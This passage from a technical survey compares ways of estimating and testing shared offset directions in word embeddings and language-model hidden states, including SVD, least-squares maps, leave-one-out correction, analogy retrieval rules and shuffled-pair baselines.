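The second direction has the largest value among the vectors perpendicular to the first, and each later direction has the largest value among the vectors perpendicular to all earlier ones. The first k directions span the k-dimensional subspace closest to the offsets. The square of each singular value on the diagonal of S is the part of the offsets' total squared length that falls along the corresponding direction.

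In the example, v₁ is (0.11, 0.99). It accounts for 98% of the squared length and lies within one degree of the mean. The decomposition does not determine its sign, since −v₁ gives the same sum. *EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for adding vectors to language models, chooses the sign by checking which of the two groups of examples has the higher average dot product with the direction.

Subtracting the mean first gives a very different result. The three offsets become (0, 0), (−0.2, −0.1) and (0.2, 0.1), which all lie on the line through the origin and (2, 1), 58 degrees away from the mean. This direction accounts for 100% of the remaining variation, but it describes how the pairs differ from one another, not what they have in common. Im and Li note that when all offsets are equal, subtracting the mean leaves no variation, so there is no leading direction.

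This mistake is easy to make because the method is usually called principal component analysis (PCA), which normally includes subtracting the mean, and many programs do so automatically. Published descriptions also differ on centring. *VERB* (2021) notes that offsets need no centring because they are already differences. *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?* (2026) assumes that the offsets average to zero across pairs, which cannot be true of offsets that all point roughly the same way.

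Centring each pair on its own midpoint is harmless, because the two words become dᵢ/2 and −dᵢ/2, which already average to zero. The leading directions are therefore the same as those of the uncentred offsets dᵢ. *Exploring the Linear Subspace Hypothesis in Gender Bias Mitigation* (2020) describes a well-known method for finding a gender subspace that centres pairs this way, and *EasySteer* offers it as an option. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* instead multiplies each offset by +1 or −1 at random before the analysis. This makes the average small, so subtracting it leaves most of the shared part intact.

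Im and Li found that the mean offset worked better than the leading direction for steering a Llama chat model. They estimated vectors for seven behaviours, such as refusing requests, added them to the model's hidden states and tested it on multiple-choice questions. The mean offset scored higher on all seven, for example 90% against 64% for refusal. But they define the leading direction as the one in which the offsets vary most. This implies subtracting the mean offset first, which would explain the lower scores. The behaviours are also far more complex than a change of word ending. The experiment is therefore a reason to avoid centring across pairs, but weaker evidence against singular value decomposition without centring.

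A single wrong pair can also turn v₁ more than it turns the mean, because squaring gives long offsets extra weight. If a wrongly matched fourth pair adds the offset (3, 0) to the example, v₁ turns by 80 degrees and ends up almost parallel to that offset, while the mean turns by 42 degrees and the sum of unit-length offsets by 18.

To decide how many directions to keep, researchers look at how fast the singular values fall. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016) found one dominant direction in ten gender pairs, but points out that ten noisy vectors would also show some decline by chance. *Attenuating Bias in Word Vectors* (2019) therefore compared ten gender pairs with ten random pairs, averaged over 100 draws, and concluded that only the first direction was worth keeping. *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* reports a similar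 contrast in recent language models. With nine superlatives, comparison with random pairs is essential because nine offsets always fit into nine dimensions, and even if they were perpendicular and equal in length, the first direction would account for 11% of the total.

### A least-squares map

The third estimator fits a matrix W that minimises

Σ |W xᵢ − yᵢ|²

If the columns of X are the base vectors and the columns of Y are their counterparts, the least-squares solution is W = Y Xᵀ (X Xᵀ)⁻¹, provided that the base vectors span the whole space. A matrix allows the offset to vary from word to word, and it also works when the two languages have separately trained embeddings. The coordinates of such embeddings are unrelated, so subtracting a French vector from an English one would be meaningless.

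A linear map is difficult to estimate because it needs so much data. In LLaMA-2's 4,096-dimensional space, the matrix has 4,096² ≈ 16.8 million entries. Each word pair supplies 4,096 numbers, so the 46 English-to-French pairs supply only about 188,000 and the nine superlative pairs about 37,000.

| What is estimated | Free numbers in 4,096 dimensions | Pairs it can fit exactly even if matched at random |
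|---|---|---|
| Mean offset | 4,096 | 1 |
| Subspace with five directions | about 20,000 | 5 |
| Full matrix | about 16.8 million | up to 4,096 |

The limit for the matrix assumes that no base vector is a combination of the others.

The toy adjectives from earlier show that a matrix can fit word pairs exactly without capturing the relation between them. With *easy* at (2, 1), *easiest* at (4, 5), *lucky* at (1, 5) and *luckiest* at (3, 9), the matrix with rows (17/9, 2/9) and (16/9, 13/9) maps both adjectives exactly to their superlatives. Another matrix, with rows (11/9, 5/9) and (40/9, 1/9), maps *easy* exactly to *luckiest* and *lucky* exactly to *easiest*. If we add *happy* at (4, 2) and *happiest* at (6, 6), the offset is again (2, 4), but the first matrix maps *happy* to (8, 10), because *happy* is twice *easy* and a matrix must then return twice *easiest*. Adding the mean offset gives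 the correct superlative for all three adjectives.

With fewer than 4,096 pairs, the formula above fails and infinitely many matrices fit equally well. A common choice is the one with the smallest sum of squared entries. Its prediction for any new word is a weighted sum of the counterparts in the training list. With the nine superlatives, it could only approximate *luckiest* by a weighted sum of *worst* and the other eight.

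Researchers can limit this freedom by penalizing large entries in the matrix, or departures from the identity matrix, which leaves every word unchanged. The second penalty suits inflection better, since an adjective and its superlative have much in common. Researchers can also allow only rotations and reflections, as much work on translation does, or derive the matrix from the model's computation instead of fitting it to word pairs.

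### Leave-one-out estimation

All these estimators score better on the pairs used to fit them than on new ones. Leave-one-out estimation corrects for this by testing each pair against a direction computed from all the others. In the example, the third offset, (0.3, 1.1), has a cosine of 0.99 with the mean of all three. Leaving it out changes the mean to (0, 0.95) and lowers the cosine to 0.96.

The correction is small here because the offsets nearly agree, but it matters much more when they don't. If n offsets of length 1 are all perpendicular to one another, each has a cosine of 1/√n with their mean, because the mean includes it. Fournier and colleagues calculate that 50 such offsets would average 0.14. By the same formula, 46 translation pairs would average 0.15, 19 comparatives 0.23 and 9 superlatives 0.33. The relation with the fewest pairs would look the most regular, even though the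 offsets in each relation have nothing in common. With leave-one-out estimation, all of these cosines are zero.

When the offsets do share a direction, the inflation is smaller but still depends on the length of the list. If nine offsets all have a cosine of 0.3 with one another, each has a cosine of 0.61 with the mean of all nine, but only 0.48 with the mean of the other eight. With 46 offsets, these cosines are 0.56 and 0.53. Park and colleagues, whose lists range from 4 to 63 pairs, leave out each pair when testing it and compare the result with the offsets of 100,000 random word pairs.

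Leave-one-out estimation also works for subspaces and matrices, but the subspace or matrix has to be refitted for each pair left out. Drozd and colleagues save time on BATS by leaving out two pairs at once and estimating from the other 48.

Leave-one-out testing only works if the omitted pair is new. If a bilingual list contains both *big : grand* and *tall : grand*, leaving out one still leaves *grand* in the estimate, so pairs that share a word should be left out together. The test also doesn't detect a bias that affects the whole list. If every superlative is rarer than its base form, the omitted pair will agree with the others partly because of frequency. If researchers try several layers, formulas or numbers of directions and keep the one with the best leave-one-out score, that score is too high. They need a further set of pairs to test their choice.

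## Testing by predicting the missing word

Most early evidence for shared offsets comes from retrieval tests such as the Microsoft and Google questions. Write a question as a : b :: c : ?, for example *easy* : *easiest* :: *lucky* : ?, and call the right answer d. The standard rule adds the offset b − a to c and chooses the word w, other than a, b and c, that maximises

cos(w, b − a + c)

Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations*, showed that this rule can be rewritten without any offset. If every word vector has length 1, the cosine equals w · (b − a + c) divided by the length of b − a + c. That length is the same for every candidate, so it has no effect on which one wins. Multiplying out the rest gives

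cos(w, b) − cos(w, a) + cos(w, c)

because the dot product of two vectors of length 1 is their cosine. The rule therefore looks for a word that is similar to *easiest* and to *lucky* but not to *easy*. Researchers call it the additive rule, or 3CosAdd. The second formula always picks the same word as the first, but it makes plain that a word can win by being very similar to b or c, whether or not the offsets are parallel.

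### From adding similarities to multiplying them

The additive rule sums similarities, so one large similarity can determine its result. In Levy and Goldberg's example, *London* : *England* :: *Baghdad* : ?, the rule returns *Mosul* instead of *Iraq*. The figures below come from count-based vectors, which have one entry for each context word at each of the two positions on either side of the word. Each entry measures how much more often the word and that context occur together than by chance.

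| Candidate | Similarity to *England* | Similarity to *London* | Similarity to *Baghdad* | Additive score | Multiplicative score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Mosul* | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.244 | 0.244 | 0.236 |
| *Iraq* | 0.049 | 0.038 | 0.206 | 0.217 | 0.259 |

*Iraq* is 1.6 times as similar to *England* as *Mosul* is, but both similarities are small, so this adds only 0.018 to its score. *Mosul* gains 0.038 from being closer to *Baghdad*, although the ratio there is only 1.2. To make ratios count instead of differences, Levy and Goldberg take the logarithm of each similarity before adding. The sum log cos(w, b) − log cos(w, a) + log cos(w, c) is largest for the word that maximises

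cos(w, b) cos(w, c) / (cos(w, a) + ε)

where ε = 0.001 prevents division by zero. Under this multiplicative rule, *Iraq* wins. Levy and Goldberg compared the two rules on vectors from 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia (percentage of correct answers):

| Vectors | Rule | Microsoft questions | Google questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip-gram | Additive | 54.0 | 62.7 |
| Skip-gram | Multiplicative | 59.1 | 66.7 |
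| Count-based | Additive | 29.0 | 45.1 |
| Count-based | Multiplicative | 56.8 | 68.2 |

The gain is far larger for the count-based vectors, perhaps because their entries, and therefore their cosines, are never negative. Cosines between skip-gram vectors can be negative, so Levy and Goldberg first replace each cosine x by (1 + x)/2. For small x, log(1 + x) is close to x, so adding these logarithms is almost the same as adding the cosines. Later comparisons with learned vectors found little difference between the rules. Linzen measured an average gain of 3 percentage points, and Finley, Farmer and Pakhomov (2017), in *What Analogies Reveal about Word Vectors and their Compositionality*, found the results virtually indistinguishable.

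Levy and Goldberg also tried a rule that uses only direction, choosing the w for which w − c is most nearly parallel to b − a. It answered only 14.5% of the Google questions correctly with skip-gram vectors, and less than 1% with count-based vectors. They attribute this to the rule ignoring distance. Given *man* : *woman* :: *king* : ?, the rule is likely to find a female word, but not necessarily a royal one. The additive rule succeeds largely because it also requires the answer to be close to c.

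The breakdown by relation used the multiplicative rule. Skip-gram vectors got 86% of the comparatives and 57% of the superlatives in Google's test set right, while count-based vectors got 78% and 63%. One word, *higher*, accounted for 34 of the skip-gram vectors' mistakes on comparatives, nearly a fifth of the total. On verbs, both kinds of vector were over ten times as likely to produce the wrong form of the right verb as the right form of the wrong verb.

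### Why the question words are excluded

The predicted point is p = c + (b − a), so its distance from c is the length of the offset b − a. Its distance from the right answer, d, is the length of the difference between the two offsets, (d − c) − (b − a). If the offset b − a has length 0.3 and the prediction misses d by 0.5, then c is closer to p than d is, and a search of the whole vocabulary cannot return d. It returns c unless some other word is even closer. The same holds for a cosine search when the word vectors have length 1, because the word with the highest cosine to p is then also the closest to p.

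The test can count a prediction as correct even when the offsets b − a and d − c are perpendicular. Suppose b − a has length 0.3 and d − c has length 0.4. By Pythagoras, d is then exactly 0.5 from the predicted point p = c + b − a. Once c is excluded, the test picks d if no other permitted word lies within 0.5 of p.

But without the exclusion, the search can fail even when the offsets are related. If both offsets have the same length, p is closer to d than to c only if the cosine between the offsets exceeds 0.5. Two offsets with a cosine of 0.3 agree far better than random directions in 300 dimensions, but the unrestricted search would still rank c above d. Averaging many such offsets doesn't solve the problem. If each has length 1, their average has length 0.55, so p is 0.55 from c but 0.84 from d.

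Excluding the question words greatly raises accuracy. When Linzen searched the full vocabulary on the Google questions, the nearest word was c in 93% of cases and b in 5%. Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017), in *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, repeated the experiment on BATS with GloVe vectors. Allowing the question words as answers reduced accuracy on inflections from 59.5% to 10.5% for the additive rule and from 62.8% to 34.1% for the multiplicative rule. Even then, the additive rule ranked the right answer among the top three words in 72.2% of inflection questions.

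Linzen acknowledges that a person solving the question would also rule out the three given words, but he objects that building this rule into a program makes its success weaker evidence about the geometry of the vectors. The rule also makes some questions impossible to answer correctly. Rogers and colleagues give the example *snow* : *white* :: *sugar* : ?, whose answer, *white*, is one of the given words. This rarely happens with comparatives and superlatives, but it would happen with a plural such as *sheep*, which has the same form as its singular.

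### Baselines that ignore the offset

If c is usually the nearest word to p, then excluding it may simply hand the win to c's nearest neighbour. Linzen tested how often that neighbour is the right answer, using three sets of skip-gram vectors that differed in how many words on each side counted as context. One baseline ignores both a and b and returns the word closest to c. Another ignores only a and returns the word closest to b + c. The overall scores on the Google questions, in percent, were:

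| Context words on each side | Additive rule | Closest to b + c | Closest to c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 53 | 12 | 11 |
| 5 | 60 | 31 | 24 |
| 10 | 58 | 32 | 25 |

The additive rule beat the baselines in every category, but the margins differed greatly. The vectors with the smallest window had the lowest score but the largest margin, so they provide the strongest evidence for consistent offsets.

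A high score can be misleading, as with plurals. In embeddings trained with five context words on each side, the word closest to the singular was the right plural 70% of the time, and Rogers and colleagues report that the additive rule improved on this by only 10 points. When Linzen subtracted the offset instead of adding it, which should move the prediction away from the plural, 45% of the answers were still right. Across all categories, the additive rule's accuracy ranged from 13% to 90%. It did well on comparatives and capitals and poorly on currencies and adverbs. Linzen found that the baselines did poorly on superlatives, so closeness alone cannot explain the correct answers there.

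Finley and colleagues measured comparatives and superlatives against a similar baseline. They scored each question by reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right answer comes first, 1/2 if it comes second and 1/10 if it comes tenth. This gives credit for near misses, which accuracy does not. Their baseline ranks words by closeness to b or to c, whichever puts the right answer higher. No real solver could do this, because it requires knowing the answer, so the baseline is generous. These are their averages for word2vec vectors trained on Wikipedia:

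| Questions | Additive rule | Baseline | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google: base to comparative | 0.90 | 0.32 | 0.58 |
| Google: base to superlative | 0.71 | 0.11 | 0.60 |
| Google: singular to plural | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.13 |
| Microsoft: base to comparative | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| Microsoft: comparative to base | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.32 |
| Microsoft: base to superlative | 0.52 | 0.09 | 0.43 |
| Microsoft: superlative to base | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
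| BATS: base to comparative | 0.57 | 0.15 | 0.42 |
| BATS: base to superlative | 0.47 | 0.10 | 0.37 |

In the Google test set, plurals score higher than superlatives, but superlatives gain more than four times as much over the baseline. Comparatives and superlatives both show large gains in all three test sets, which is good evidence that the example pair helps. The gains are smaller outside the Google set even when the vectors and the relation are the same, so they also depend on the choice of words. Finley and colleagues compared Google's comparatives with Microsoft's, and Google's gender pairs with those in BATS. In both comparisons, the set with more distinct words had a lower baseline and a smaller gain.

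Another check is to reverse the questions. "*Easiest* is to *easy* as *luckiest* is to what?" uses the same two offsets with their signs changed, so the angle between them is the same. If a test measured only how well offsets agree, its score should not change. Linzen found that accuracy fell by 11 points on average when he reversed the Google questions. Common capitals fell from 90% to 53%. US cities fell from 69% to 17%, which makes sense because a city has one state but a state has many cities. Across relations, the change in accuracy was correlated with the change in the closest-to-c baseline (a correlation of 0.72).

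The Microsoft adjectives in the table also score lower in reverse. For comparatives, the baseline score falls too, as Linzen's account predicts. For superlatives, the additive rule's score falls from 0.52 to 0.38 while the baseline rises slightly, from 0.09 to 0.15, so the answer's closeness to the question words cannot explain the drop.

### Accuracy and closeness to the answer

Rogers and colleagues grouped the BATS questions by the cosine between c and the right answer. The table shows the percent accuracy with GloVe vectors for some of these groups. The last column is for a method that combines a classifier with similarity.

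| Cosine between c and the answer | Additive rule | Multiplicative rule | Classifier and similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 7.1 | 7.6 | 20.8 |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 17.3 | 19.6 | 47.9 |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 56.2 | 56.9 | 76.4 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 85.5 | 81.3 | 88.5 |

The trend was the same for word2vec vectors. Accuracy also rose when a was closer to b and, for most of the range, when b was closer to the answer. Rogers and colleagues conclude that analogy scores largely reflect which relations link close neighbours in a given set of vectors. Inflected forms of a word occur in similar contexts, so their vectors tend to be close, and most models score well on them.

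The trend is strong, but it does not isolate the effect of closeness, because the groups mix 40 relations and the relations with close pairs may also have more consistent offsets. Comparing close and distant pairs within a single relation, such as superlatives, would separate the two explanations better. Accuracy was also higher for answers with many close neighbours, although one would expect these to be harder to pick out. The additive rule got 11% right when the cosine between the answer and its fifth-nearest neighbour was between 0.4 and 0.5, and 44% when it was between 0.6 and 0.7.

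They also give an example in which the question is always *marry* : ?, with *remarry* as the right answer, and only the example pair changes. Of the ten pairs they list, only *apply* : *reapply* gives *remarry*. *Tell* : *retell* gives *betrothed*, *appear* : *reappear* gives *marries* and *adjust* : *readjust* gives *marrying*. The distance from *marry* to *remarry* is the same throughout, so the different answers must come from differences between the example pairs. The margins are often small. With *engage* : *reengage*, for instance, *eloped* scores 0.52 and *remarry* 0.51.

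### Using many pairs at once

Besides the mean offset, Drozd and colleagues tried a method that learns from a whole list of pairs without using an offset at all. They call it LRCos. For superlatives, it would work as follows:

1. Train a logistic regression, a probe that outputs a probability, to recognise superlatives. The positive examples are the superlatives in the list, and the negative examples are their base forms and some random words.
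2. For each word in the vocabulary, multiply the probability that it is a superlative by its cosine with *lucky*.
3. Return the word with the highest product.

As with the mean offset, they left the pairs being tested out of the training list. Accuracy on the ten BATS inflections, in percent, was:

| Method | Compressed counts | GloVe | Skip-gram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offset of one pair | 44.0 | 59.9 | 61.0 |
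| Mean offset | 51.2 | 68.8 | 69.8 |
| Classifier and similarity | 65.2 | 74.6 | 87.2 |

The classifier raised the single-pair score by 15 to 26 points, while the mean offset raised it by 7 to 9. For words formed with prefixes and suffixes, such as *create* : *recreate*, the classifier raised the accuracy of skip-gram vectors from 11.2% to 45.6%, while the mean offset raised it to 15.2%. On Russian noun cases with compressed counts, the classifier scored 43.1%, the mean offset 19.2%, and a single offset 18.0%.

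These gains show that the vectors can contain the information even when the additive rule scores low. But a classifier can succeed without parallel offsets, so this one's success is not evidence for a constant offset.

The classifier and the additive rule also make different mistakes. On questions such as *follow* : *follows*, with compressed counts, 43% of the additive rule's answers were another form of a question word, such as *accepting* instead of *accepts*. The classifier eliminated these errors and raised accuracy from 35% to 78%, but it more often returned the right form of the wrong verb. Given *ask* : *asks* and *happen*, it answered *realizes*. Rogers and colleagues found that allowing the question words as answers changed the classifier's score on inflections only from 77.9% to 78.3%, so it had little need for the exclusion rule.

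### The parallelogram and human judgement

Liu and colleagues defend the parallelogram against the objection that it adds little beyond closeness to c, which explains many correct answers. They distinguish the answers people give from the answers people consider good. They took 846 questions for which Peterson (2020) had collected human answers and had six language models answer them too. Then 390 people rated, from 1 to 7, how closely the relation between c and each answer resembled the relation between a and b.

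Raters scored answers from five of the six models slightly higher on average than people's answers, by 0.08 to 0.18 points. To find out why, Liu and colleagues computed the cosine between b − a and d − c in GloVe vectors, where d is now the answer given. The models' advantage was larger on questions where their answers fitted the parallelogram better than people's answers did. Greater closeness to c did not increase the advantage, and went with a slightly smaller one when the other factors were held constant. This is evidence that the offset captures something about the relation that closeness does not.

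Liu and colleagues also measured the parallelogram in hidden states from four of the language models, where its fit predicted the ratings less well than the fit in GloVe did. The standardised coefficient was 0.19 for GloVe, 0.03 to 0.09 for the hidden states of isolated words, and lower still for words in context. So a model can produce answers that fit a parallelogram in GloVe without having a similarly clear one in its hidden states. Even with GloVe the relationship was modest, and the questions that people rated were about meaning, such as *joke* : *laughter*, rather than inflection.

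The study also shows that a comparison of rules can depend heavily on the choice of measure. Closeness to c beat the parallelogram on average rank, but 1% of people's answers accounted for half of the parallelogram's average, because it ranked them extremely low in a list of 2.2 million words. The parallelogram placed more of the human answers near the top of the list, which is the part that matters in a retrieval test, and closeness overtook it only at rank 33.

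### Reporting a retrieval score

A useful report gives a separate score for each relation and direction, along with the number of distinct word pairs used to compute it. It also specifies which words could be answers and which were excluded, because choosing among a few related words is much easier than searching a whole vocabulary. Reporting scores with and without the exclusions shows how often the offset is large and accurate enough to move the prediction closer to the correct word than to c.

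Linzen recommends reporting the closest-to-c baseline with every score, and possibly the b + c baseline too. The difference from the baseline is more informative than the score itself. For Google's superlatives, a score of 0.71 against a closest-to-c baseline of 0.11 is strong evidence that the example pair contributes, while 0.84 against 0.71 for plurals is much weaker evidence. Reciprocal rank, or the share of right answers in the top five, also captures near misses. Average rank is less suitable because a few very bad misses can dominate it.

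A comparison between models should use more than one retrieval rule, because the rule can change which model scores higher. On the Google questions, Drozd and colleagues' GloVe vectors scored higher than their skip-gram vectors with single offsets (79.6% to 75.1%), but lower with mean offsets (79.1% to 80.3%) and with the classifier (73.7% to 79.8%). Even a large gain over the baselines does not establish that the words' offsets are parallel. Fournier and colleagues show that part of the success may come from how whole groups of words, such as base forms and superlatives, are arranged in the space, so a claim about parallel offsets requires measuring the offsets themselves.

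## Testing whether the differences are parallel

To find out whether a transformation has a direction, one can skip the search for a word and measure the angles between offsets. Fournier and colleagues explain why retrieval accuracy is a poor substitute. Let c be the word in the question, d its counterpart and o the offset of the example pair. Leaving lengths aside, the score of the right answer is

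(c + o) · d = c · d + o · (d − c) + o · c

Only the second term compares the two offsets. The first measures how close the two words are, and the third does not involve the answer. In word2vec vectors trained on Google News, the first term was the largest on the BATS relations. The second was positive for all 40 relations but usually much smaller. The offsets were about as long as the word vectors, so their length does not explain why the second term was small.

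### How closely the offsets agree

Fournier and colleagues summarise the agreement in an offset concentration score, the average cosine between different offsets of the same relation. With N offsets dᵢ, each scaled to length 1 as uᵢ = dᵢ / |dᵢ|, it is

OCS = (1 / (N(N − 1))) Σ uᵢ · uⱼ, summed over all i ≠ j

The score is 1 if all offsets are parallel and about 0 if they point in random directions. No offset is compared with itself, so the score needs no leave-one-out correction.

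For inflections, the word2vec offsets had an average cosine of 0.295, which is an angle of 73 degrees. *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies* (Fournier and Dunbar, 2021) describes such offsets as closer to perpendicular than to parallel. The average is also well below the 0.5 that equally long offsets need to answer correctly when the words in the analogy question are allowed as answers. When Fournier and colleagues allowed them, accuracy on inflections fell from 69% to 10%.

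The offsets are much closer to parallel in some other embeddings. *CWoMP* (2026) trains embeddings for analysing words into their meaningful parts, and tests them on Tsez, a language of the Caucasus. For one change of case ending, the offsets of 20 stems had an average cosine of 0.79, and the averages for the other changes were at least 0.70. These offsets are clearly similar, but a high cosine does not by itself show that the right words are paired.

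### Why the pairs have to be shuffled

In the toy space used earlier, the offset from *easy* to *easiest* and the offset from *lucky* to *luckiest* are both (2, 4). If we swap the superlatives, the offsets become (1, 8) and (3, 0), and their cosine drops from 1 to 0.12. If every superlative were instead ten times as far from its base form, with *easiest* at (22, 41) and *luckiest* at (21, 45), the swapped offsets would be (19, 44) and (21, 36), with a cosine of 0.99. The superlatives would be so far from the base forms that every offset from a base form to a superlative would point in nearly the same direction.

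A simple model shows how strong this effect is. Suppose that the centres of the two word classes are a distance Δ apart and that words scatter around their own centre at a typical distance s, independently and in many dimensions. Two offsets between randomly paired words then have a cosine of about

Δ² / (Δ² + 2s²)

If Δ equals s, this is 1/3. An average cosine of 0.3 could therefore arise just because superlatives occupy a different region from base forms.

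To measure the effect, Fournier and colleagues built artificial relations from the BATS words. The table gives the average offset concentration of these relations in the word2vec vectors.

| Word pairs | Inflections | Derivations | Facts about the world | Dictionary relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real pairs | 0.295 | 0.156 | 0.198 | 0.031 |
| Same words, partners shuffled | 0.111 | 0.088 | 0.170 | 0.015 |
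| Second words from another relation of the same type | 0.147 | 0.120 | 0.260 | 0.093 |
| Random first words | 0.090 | 0.075 | 0.204 | 0.069 |
| Random second words | 0.063 | 0.060 | 0.137 | 0.059 |

For facts such as capitals, shuffling the pairs hardly lowers the score, and replacing every first word with a random one raises it slightly. Most of the agreement among these offsets therefore reflects word class. For inflections, shuffling lowers the score by more than half, so the correct pairing matters far more, although over a third of the score remains.

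The score was 0.000 when both words were random. Comparing against random word pairs, as Park and colleagues do for their projections, therefore rules out chance agreement but not an effect of word class.

### Measuring what the correct pairing adds

The pairing consistency score compares two sets of cosines, one from the true offsets and one from shuffled offsets. Fournier and colleagues keep the first words in place, shuffle the second words while avoiding true pairs, and compute the cosines again. They then calculate the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen true cosine is higher than a randomly chosen shuffled one. If the true cosines are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the shuffled ones 0.25, 0.1 and 0, the true cosine is higher in 8 of the 9 comparisons, so the AUC is 0.89. The score is the average over 50 shuffles:

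PCS = (1/50) Σ AUC(true cosines, cosines of one shuffle)

A score of 0.5 means that the correct pairing adds nothing, and 1 means that every true cosine exceeds every shuffled one. All the artificial relations scored about 0.5, as they should. The real relations scored as follows, with retrieval accuracy for comparison:

| Embedding | Retrieval accuracy, inflections (%) | PCS, inflections | PCS, derivations | PCS, facts | PCS, dictionary relations |
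|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 69 | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| GloVe | 65 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| dict2vec | 50 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| Numberbatch | 36 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| BERT, static token vectors | 57 | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| GPT-2, static token vectors | 12 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Inflections and derivations pass the test in all six embeddings. Factual relations score only modestly above chance, and dictionary relations barely above it. The embeddings also rank differently on consistency than on retrieval accuracy. Numberbatch, which draws on a database of general knowledge as well as text, has the most consistent inflections but the second-lowest retrieval accuracy. Each figure averages up to ten relations, so the table supports the result for inflections as a group but doesn't establish that comparatives or superlatives pass on their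 own.

The score also depends on how close the two words of a pair are. As noted earlier, shuffling the partners leaves the mean offset b̂ unchanged. It therefore leaves unchanged the sum of all dot products between offsets, including each offset's product with itself:

Σ |dᵢ|² + Σ dᵢ · dⱼ (over i ≠ j) = N² |b̂|²

If the true offsets have larger dot products with one another than the shuffled offsets do, the true offsets must be shorter overall. In the original toy space, the true offsets have squared lengths of 20 and 20 and a dot product of 20, and the swapped offsets have squared lengths of 65 and 9 and a dot product of 3. In both cases, the squared lengths plus twice the dot product add up to 80. The equation is exact for dot products and only a guide for cosines. It still helps explain why Fournier and colleagues found higher pairing consistency in relations whose words are close together.

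So a relation can pass this test without having a constant offset. Suppose every superlative's vector is 0.3 times its base form's vector plus a fixed vector b. The offset is then b minus 0.7 times the base vector, which differs from word to word. The offsets vary even more when base forms are paired with the wrong superlatives, so the true pairs would still pass. Passing rules out word class as the whole explanation, but the concentration score is still needed to judge how nearly parallel the offsets are.

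The number of pairs limits how strong the evidence from shuffling can be. Fifty pairs give 1,225 cosines, but these are not independent because they all come from the same 50 offsets. Four pairs can be matched in only 24 ways, so even if the true matching scores best, the probability of that happening by chance is 1 in 24, or about 4%.

### When the shuffled baseline is already high

Some comparisons produce high scores under almost any pairing. In *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*, Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026) studied metaphors such as "importance is size", which matches *small* with *minor* and *huge* with *important*. They represented each concept by a language model's average hidden state on texts that express it, minus the average on texts that do not. They then computed the differences between concepts within each domain, such as *huge* minus *small*.

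The main test by Cowley and colleagues compares the angles among all the size differences with the angles among all the importance differences, and measures the agreement by rank correlation. It does not test whether *huge* minus *small* is parallel to *important* minus *minor*. For a baseline, they shuffled which concepts were matched across the two domains. In Gemma 2 2B, 5% of shuffles gave a correlation above a threshold that ranged from 0.54 to 0.87, depending on the domains and the layer. A correlation of 0.8 could therefore be ordinary even when the concepts are matched incorrectly.

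The baseline is high because many differences share a concept. If x, y and z are unrelated vectors of length 1, then y − x and z − x have a cosine of 0.5, since both contain −x. Differences with no concept in common have a cosine of about 0. This pattern appears in both domains regardless of how the concepts are matched, so the two sets of angles correlate. Any test that uses every difference within a list of words has the same problem. Using a list in which each word belongs to only one pair avoids it.

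Cowley and colleagues also measured the cosines between corresponding differences directly, which is closer to the test for parallel offsets. These are the results for layer 10, with the value that 5% of shuffles exceeded:

| Domains | Average cosine | Shuffled baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Size and importance | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| War and argument | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Food and ideas | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Pairs of professions | 0.36 | 0.20 |

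All four beat the baseline, but the angles are still between 69 and 84 degrees. The two tests can also disagree. Pairs of professions, such as medicine and law, have the highest cosines, yet only 2 of 10 pairs passed the correlation test. Two domains can also have similar internal arrangements without sharing directions. Words for states of water and temperatures in Celsius passed the correlation test easily, with a correlation of 0.62 against a baseline of 0.41, although their corresponding differences had an average cosine of only 0.07.

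### Shuffled translations

Shuffling translations separates what a sentence and its translation have in common from the general difference between two languages. *Structure Retention in Embedding Spaces as a Predictor of Benchmark Performance* (Myntti, Kanerva and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to 25 models that embed whole texts. The paper described each embedding by 32 numbers, using independent component analysis to look for directions along which the embeddings vary independently. It measured how unevenly the difference between a sentence and its translation was spread over these numbers. If language were a single direction and translations otherwise matched, nearly all the difference would be in one number.

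For English and Greek, models with more concentrated differences tended to be better at finding translations, with a rank correlation of 0.904. When Myntti and colleagues shuffled the Greek sentences before subtracting, the correlation fell to 0.218. For pairs of contradictory English statements, shuffling barely changed the correlation (0.414 before and 0.436 after), so the concentration there did not depend on which statements were paired.

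They conclude that the translation result depends on the correct pairing and not just on a general shift between languages. But the shift may still be there, because shuffling leaves the average difference between English and Greek intact. Shuffling also adds differences in subject matter, which spread over the other numbers and hide that average difference. We would also expect the correlation to drop if good models had a language direction and represented the content of translations in nearly the same way.

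### Clustering and classifying offsets

Vylomova and colleagues pooled the offsets of 12,458 word pairs from 15 relations and clustered them without using the relation labels. They then scored how widely each relation's pairs were scattered across the clusters, with 0 meaning that all of them were in one cluster. With word2vec vectors, plurals scored 0.07 and three verb inflections scored between 0.05 and 0.09, while seven relations of meaning, such as part and whole, scored between 0.40 and 0.49. About 90% of the pairs like *accept : accepts* were in a single cluster. Many of the exceptions, such as *study : studies* and *run : runs*, can also be nouns. The data contained no comparatives or superlatives.

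Clusters can form around word class, however. Collective noun pairs such as *army : ants* shared a large cluster with other pairs whose second word was an animal or, in *antibiotics : bacteria*, another living thing. The offsets were similar because the second words were similar, regardless of how they related to the first words.

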